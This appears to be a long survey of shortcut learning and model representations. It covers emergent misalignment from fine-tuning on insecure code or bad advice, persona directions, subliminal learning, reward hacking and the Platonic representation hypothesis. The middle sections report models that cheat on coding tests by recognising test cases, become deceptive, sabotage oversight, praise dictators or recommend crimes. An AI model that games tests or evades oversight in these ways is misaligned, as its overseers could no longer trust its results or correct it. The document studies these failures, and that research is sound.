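| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No clock |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the pipeline identified it for three of them. For the fourth, it reported "continuous sound", which could still lead someone to the wind if they listened to the clips. The pipeline also reported "explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, because the audio models misidentified the clapping. A person therefore has to check the reported concepts and decide which don't belong.

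### Spurious for which purpose?

That decision raises an objection to the idea of a spurious correlation, because calling the background spurious seems to express a preference about how to use the classifier. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, and patients at a hospital with more pneumonia are more likely to have it. If new photographs come from the same places as the training set, a classifier that relies on the background is right 95 percent of the time, compared with only 90 percent for one that relies on the bird.

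The objection is correct about the word "spurious", but we can still measure the consequences of using a correlation once we know what the model will be used for. In the bird example, following the background is better on average when it matches the bird in more than 90 percent of new photographs, and worse below that. The hospital's pneumonia rate could help the X-ray model rank patients from several hospitals together, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patient in one ward to examine first. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that scanner and hospital can also correlate with the severity of disease, so making a model ignore them may remove a shortcut, a legitimate clue or both.

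Ravuru and Srivastava's method can distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue only because someone has already decided what the right answer depends on. When they applied it to film reviews, it found words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, but none of the 13 patterns it could test counted as a shortcut. The rewritten reviews had to keep the same sentiment, so other words presumably still conveyed it.

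Even when people agree on the task, removing a shortcut can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With a different debiasing method on CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than a simple list of insults on harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight identities, but lower accuracy on toxic comments that mentioned them. The better result depends on whether a website would rather delete harmless comments or leave abusive ones up.

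## How does later training change what a language model represents?

After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through two further kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example responses and minimise the same cross-entropy as before, counted only on the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a reward $r_i$. In simplified form, training then moves the parameters in the direction

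$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Responses that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely.

Both methods score only outputs, and only on the training prompts, so many different internal changes can fit the data equally well. Some of them also alter the answers to unrelated prompts. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe a model's output as a mixture:

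$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is a persona, meaning a kind of writer whose text the output resembles. Suppose there are two personas, an ordinary programmer who writes insecure code 5 percent of the time and a malicious one who does so 90 percent of the time. If the malicious persona has a weight of 1 percent, the model writes insecure code 5.85 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on insecure code could increase this to 81.5 percent by raising the malicious persona's weight to 90 percent. It could also reach 81.5 percent by keeping the personas' weights the same and making the ordinary programmer write insecure code 81.4 percent of the time. The loss falls from 2.84 to 0.20 either way.

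The two solutions differ when a user asks for something else. Suppose the malicious persona gives harmful answers to half of all requests for advice and the ordinary one never does. The rate of harmful advice rises from 0.5 to 45 percent if the new weights apply to every prompt, but stays at 0.5 percent with the other solution.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for agreement with human values and at least 50 for coherence.

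*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as teaching material, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

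*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reports the same result from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. In datasets that mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

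Reinforcement learning could also produce broad misalignment, which appeared in several subjects after researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains no malicious text, so the model presumably drew on something it had already learned.

### Which internal directions change

All the results so far concern behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 2.1 million. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and listed the 1,000 directions whose average activation had risen most. They then added each direction to the original model's activations to see which ones produced misaligned answers.

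The strongest direction, named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Several of the other strong directions corresponded to sarcasm.

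*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject. Directions linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, while those linked to refusals, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

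Most of the directions that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment, and the size of a change did not predict its effect on behaviour. The researchers picked about 30 plausible candidates per model by hand. Of these, 20 percent produced misaligned answers when added, while directions drawn at random from the same lists almost never did. Adding one direction in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers in 62 percent of cases, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning.

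Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, the differences in activations defined a subspace of four directions out of 5,120. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

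Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the model already had the relevant structure and that fine-tuning used it. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it did not isolate the broad effect. The study also covers only one model. The defining control failed in that model, because insecure code presented as teaching material led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the same code without that framing.

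### A general persona or nearness to the training data?

To explain these findings, Wang and colleagues propose that training makes the persona more active because this makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, which lowers the loss. The same persona is also associated with many other kinds of text, so the model's behaviour changes in other contexts too.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the change is general. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured, in the model before its harmful training, how far each question's activations were from the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the fine-tuning prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat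 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers to single questions, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest.

They also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. The format of the data accounts for some of this. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content the same.

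The results are evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a persona, because the weight $P(p \mid x)$ in the mixture can depend on the prompt, and fine-tuning may raise a harmful persona's weight most on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues reply that when they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance, with correlations from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. Instructions and fine-tuning therefore seem to change a model in different ways.

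Another explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, and behaviors from pretraining return. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. Questions that drew worse answers from the pretrained model tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned one too, though the correlations averaged only about 0.3. Erosion can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

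None of these accounts explains why training doesn't produce the narrow solution, in which the model changes only the code it writes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the broad solution is more efficient and stable. They tried different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

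The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all misalignment from a model by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which recovery at first looked almost immediate, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

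### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025, a model can pick up a trait from training data that contain no visible trace of it. This differs from emergent misalignment, where the training data contain something bad. In their best-known example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. The transfer depended on the two models starting from the same or nearly the same parameters.

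A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

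$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also covers only one small step, and moving towards $\Delta$ overall does not guarantee that the student acquires the preference itself.

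The effect may be hard to reproduce. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried to induce it in 25 runs with five models and got measurable transfer in fewer than 20 percent of the runs. Their setup may not have matched the original, since the training examples they describe give "owl" as the answer. Both their test and the original owl test measured only the models' answers.

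Language models wrote most of the datasets used to study emergent misalignment, so subliminal learning might contribute to the results. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange website. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, so model-written text isn't necessary for it. However, the highest-rated answers to the same questions also caused some misalignment, which suggests that bad content was not the only cause.

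Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did. The chemistry data were already in question-and-answer form, so the form of the text may explain why the two studies got different results.

### Shortcuts from fine-tuning

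Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as a case of spurious correlation, like the link an X-ray classifier learns between hospital and diagnosis. The people who assemble a fine-tuning dataset determine both its task and its incidental properties, such as a malicious tone or a political slant. If every example has the same incidental property, the loss can't separate that property from the task.

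Their method uses this uniformity to find the property without labels. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by roughly the sum of the gradients from all the examples. If each of 1,000 examples contributes 1 unit in the same direction, the total is 1,000. Suppose the task contributes just as much overall but spreads it evenly over 25 perpendicular directions. Each of those then receives only $1{,}000/\sqrt{25} = 200$. The largest single component of the weight change, which has the form $uv^\top$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, is therefore likely to be the shared property. The researchers find it by fine-tuning once in the ordinary way, then discard that model and train again from the start. At every step, they remove this component from the gradient $G$:

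$$G' = G - (u^\top G\,v)\,uv^\top$$

The pretrained weights keep whatever they already had in that direction, so the model can still use it, but training can't add to it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with this method.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary | With removal | Task score, ordinary | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
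| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% right-leaning | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

The task scores for code and medicine measure how well a model learned to give bad code or advice. The third dataset came from Reddit, and the test asked about political subjects other than finance. The original model leaned right on these subjects 33.6 percent of the time, and the method undid more than half of the drift. The method also led to better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, but both made the advice worse than the original model's, which had scored 1.69. The misalignment figures also depend heavily on the scoring. With incoherent answers included, the ordinary insecure-code model was misaligned 59.1 percent of the time.

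Nadaf had also tried removing his persona directions from the gradient, but this had no effect. He took his directions from activations in the original model, whereas Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the weight change itself. When they tried a direction based on activations, misalignment fell at first but partly returned with a second pass through the data. A direction that describes a persona well in the activations may not be the one along which fine-tuning changes the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method also assumes that the task is varied, because in a very uniform task the largest component could be the task itself.

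Another remedy is to change the prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the reviews so that all those mentioning ambiance had scores of 3 or 4 and the rest had scores of 0 to 2. Each prompt also listed the topics the review mentioned, which made it easy to learn the shortcut of using ambiance to predict the score. They reversed the correlation in the test reviews, and accuracy fell.

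The researchers then trained the model again on the same reviews, adding an instruction to give higher scores to those that mentioned ambiance, and tested it without the instruction. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, did much worse. Instructions that had a stronger effect on the original model's ratings also worked better in training, with a correlation of 0.90. A likely reason is that a model that already follows the instruction predicts the skewed scores, so training changes its ratings less in general. Presenting insecure code as teaching material may prevent emergent misalignment in a similar way. However, Wichers and colleagues measured only the ratings, so it is unknown how the instruction changed the model's representation of ambiance.

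Africa and Mani used the same kind of reviews to test whether training a model to be consistent with itself would remove the shortcut. The shortcut became weaker in 50 percent of 173 runs, which is what chance would give. Emergent misalignment became weaker in 72 percent of 160 runs, so this training may affect the two differently.

### Shortcuts from rewards

A reward depends only on what the grader checks, so it can also favour behaviour that its designers did not want. For example, a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers gets full marks without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems in this way became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The models scored zero for misalignment on the main test, even though their "toxic persona" direction was more active than before.

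In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious shortcut, in which a model picks the wrong tool but still answers correctly. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless label that looked like a reference to a web index.

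The researchers then put the label on mathematics problems. On a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web 40.1 percent of the time with the label and 0.9 percent without it. Accuracy was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have detected the extra searches.

The reward did not correct it because the update rule compares each solution's reward with the average. Suppose a model writes four correct solutions to a problem, two of them after a needless search. All four get a reward of 1, so the average is also 1 and training makes the searches neither more nor less likely. Yang and colleagues therefore had a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 for each one that wasn't. The rewards become 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so training makes the searches less likely. With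 this penalty, the label's effect on searching almost disappeared. The method requires a judge model that can already identify when a tool is necessary.

The opposite arrangement, with labels suggesting computer code on the mathematics problems, led to little needless use of Python on factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but had barely changed on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. This fits the update rule, which does little to reinforce a tool call that rarely leads to a reward. But the model improved much on only one of the two tasks, so the contrast could also come from some other difference between them.

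The label's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code labels on factual questions, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points. The model evidently linked searching more readily to a label that already suggested the web, an association it must have learned in earlier training. The experiments recorded tool calls and answers but no activations, so they can't show whether the label made the model represent a mathematics problem as a factual question or directly affected its choice of tool.

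## Do learned representations match the world?

A shortcut comes from a particular choice of data, labels or rewards, so a model trained with other choices need not share it. If models trained in very different ways arrived at the same representation, a likely common cause would be the world that produced all their data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as neural networks become more capable, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, with images and texts corresponding to the shadows.

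Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can come closer to the best available solution. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options among those that fit equally well.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, and each way of observing them is one-to-one, so every event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner that has to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs then ends up with representations that satisfy

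$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of finding the two observations close together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose two events each make up 1 percent of all events, and they are neighbours in 1 of every 1,000 pairs, where chance would give 1 in 10,000. Their similarity is then ln 10, or about 2.3, plus the constant. A camera and a writer who record the same events produce the same frequencies, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities.

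This applies mathematics close to that which puts the months on a circle in word embeddings to other kinds of data. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that frequent neighbours were close. The result roughly matched the arrangement of colour words in two language models, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

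In practice, different states of the world can produce the same observation. Huh and colleagues accept that perhaps no text can convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". By the data processing inequality, a representation can't contain information that its input leaves out, so they expect two models' representations to agree only as far as their inputs share information.

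### Counting shared neighbours

To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the $k = 10$ other images with the most similar representations in the vision model. For its caption, they found the 10 most similar captions in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of items that appear in both lists:

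$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\rvert}{k}$$

If the photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the pair scores 0.2. The researchers didn't know which layers would match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also increased this similarity. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest similarity score between images and text was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of every 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this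 is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

They also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items, not just close neighbours, and found a very weak trend. They argue that CKA may be too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

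### Similarity that comes from size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width, the number of activations in a layer. CKA adds up the squared correlations between every activation in one model and every activation in the other. Each of these is slightly above zero by chance, and wider layers have more of them. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with $d$ dimensions each, measured on $n$ inputs, the score is roughly

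$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width. Here it is about 0.01.

The other is depth. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will be high partly by chance. Deeper models have more pairs, so chance raises their highest score more.

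Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times. The score $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1.

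They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original type of data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after correction. More capable language models therefore agreed more with vision models on which items are near each other, but not on how near. For example, towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 3 along a road have the same nearest neighbours as towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 30, even though the distances differ.

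Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global arrangement. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same global arrangement would also have the same neighbourhoods.

### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

An item's nearest neighbours depend on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 captioned images, a vision model's closest match to a photograph of a red sports car may be any other car, and a language model's closest caption may belong to that same car because the collection has few cars. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make, so both matches are good but they no longer point to the same image.

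In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the same 1,024 query pairs but searching for neighbours in a larger collection. They mainly used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Agreement on the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

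Chance agreement for 10 neighbours falls even faster, from about 0.01 to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a small absolute overlap is evidence against convergence even if it is far above chance. In their control, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding data doesn't inevitably cause the drop.

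When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1 percent, agreement between images and text stayed stable. In a collection of a million pairs, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1 percent, but no longer did on the 10 nearest neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to newer language models. As the language models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, their agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing to rise. The upward trend partly continued when the researchers used two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. They held the vision model fixed in each comparison, so its limits might explain the levelling off, although it appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

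Short captions could also limit the agreement between vision and language models. To test this, the researchers used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then changed little. Vision and language models reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement that vision models had with one another on a measure that compares the order of all distances, and 83 to 92 percent on CKA, which depends mostly on a few dominant directions.

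The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. That fits less neatly with their result for single ImageNet classes, where only details differ. There, agreement between the two kinds reached 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models, which is higher than for the photographs as a whole.

### What survives?

Gröger and colleagues argue that local agreement survives but global agreement mostly doesn't. Koepke and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that coarse agreement survives but fine agreement doesn't. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both teams find agreement at the scale of ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about the nearest 1 percent, which Gröger and colleagues call local and Koepke and colleagues call coarse.

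Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement in the global arrangement rises with capability, while Koepke and colleagues mainly ask how high it is. Two models can share substantial global structure without sharing more of it as they improve, in which case they would agree but not show the convergence that the hypothesis predicts.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction itself in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the global trend can disappear because Gröger and colleagues calibrate a maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. Suppose one pair of layers has a raw score of 0.7 and a chance score of 0.2, while a wider pair has 0.8 for both. The highest raw score and the highest chance score are then both 0.8, so the corrected result is zero, even though the narrower pair matches well above chance. Shi and colleagues also point out that the Platonic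 hypothesis claims a very strict form of agreement, while its evidence, shared neighbours, is one of the weakest forms. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates the relations between items from their distances, at both local and global scales.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, defend the hypothesis and try to explain why neighbourhoods agree better than distances. In their account, each object has a few attributes, and its representation is roughly a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The similarity of two objects is then approximately

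$$f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2) \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} M_{1i}\,M_{2i} + \text{interference} + \text{noise}$$

where $M_{1i}$ and $M_{2i}$ are the weights of attribute $i$ in the two objects. The interference comes from directions that aren't quite perpendicular. A tomato and a strawberry share more attributes than a tomato and a bus, so the strawberry is the closer neighbour in any model that captures those attributes well. But a vision model may give redness a large weight and a language model may give it a small one, which changes the distances.

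The researchers tested the account's predictions. Language models agreed more with text-embedding models on common words than on rare ones, as expected if training on more examples reduces the noise. Sparse autoencoders often produced features that agreed better between images and text than the original activations did.

Bangachev and colleagues offer a different reason why wider models have higher CKA scores. More dimensions leave room for the attribute directions to be closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference. They found that the learned directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the raw representations weren't. They object that reasoning about random numbers may not carry over to structured representations. However, Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test uses each model's real activations and doesn't assume they are random. Both effects could be present.

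### Untrained models can agree too

The similarity between models' representations may not come from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones with random parameters. Agreement on nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

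Width can't explain the neighbour scores, because the chance level for five neighbours out of 800 is below 0.01. More likely, untrained networks of similar design preserve similar properties of the same text, such as its length or last few words. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes the models less similar.

The size of the difference depends on the layer, though. In trained models, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. The earlier layers of trained models were therefore about as alike as the untrained models. The comparison also covers only models that receive the same kind of input. A photograph and its caption are encoded as different numbers, so similar architectures alone much less plausibly explain why vision and language models agree.

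Trained models' representations were also more alike on problems most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. If models agreed because they represented reality correctly, one would expect them to agree more on the problems they get right. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of hard problems, which makes the models' representations more alike.

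Architecture can also limit convergence even when networks learn the same task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. The networks had the same design but received their images through different fixed encoders. Those with transformer encoders mostly became more alike during training, and the researchers could transplant layers between several of them with limited loss of performance. The network with a convolutional encoder stayed different from the others.

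### Agreement with each other and with the world

Even complete agreement between models would not show what they represent, as with the two lesion classifiers that both track the ruler. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence is compatible with the weaker conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence but argues that calling its endpoint a representation of reality adds an interpretation. In Huh and colleagues' proof, that endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generates the data.

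The objection matters in practice because people choose what to record. Newspapers describe and photograph plane crashes far more often than safe landings. A language model and a vision model trained on newspapers could therefore both associate aircraft with fire. This shared association would reflect a real regularity, but one in news coverage more than in aviation. This problem can't arise in the idealised proof because every event there leaves exactly one trace in each kind of data.

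Agreement between models can also be superficial. For example, many models' number embeddings contain the same periodic patterns, but a linear probe can read a number's last digit from only some of these embeddings. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly. It also worked on other models, though its 66 percent accuracy was only about 3 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers, so the models shared this information but their answers hardly depended on it.

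### A model that predicts orbits

A more direct test is to train a model on data from a world whose laws are known and check whether it learns them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

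$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

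They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

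The transformer may have been unable to infer the strength of the force in an unfamiliar solar system, because it received only positions. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. This limitation would not explain a formula that omits distance, however, or the poor predictions for our own solar system, where training included examples of the true forces.

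### Respecting and distinguishing states

A model could fail a single task by chance, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures how a model tends to generalize from a small amount of new data, without examining activations as a linear probe does.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The model receives a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the true state is the walker's current position. "Right, stay" and "stay, right" are different inputs but lead to the same state. The researchers randomly assign the label 0 or 1 to each position, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They then repeat this with new random labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

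If the model thinks in terms of positions, two sequences that end in the same place should always get the same prediction. This is respecting state. Two sequences that end in different places should not consistently get the same prediction, which is distinguishing state. With $\phi(x)$ for the state that input $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two measures are

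$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\bigr)$$

A model needs to both respect states and distinguish them. One that always predicts 0 respects every state but distinguishes none, while one that memorises each sequence separately can distinguish states without respecting them.

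The researchers also applied the test to Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of pieces and the input is the list of moves so far. The table gives scores for two architectures, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Pretrained" means the model had first learned to predict the next move.

| Model | Walker, respects | Walker, distinguishes | Othello, respects | Othello, distinguishes |
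|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
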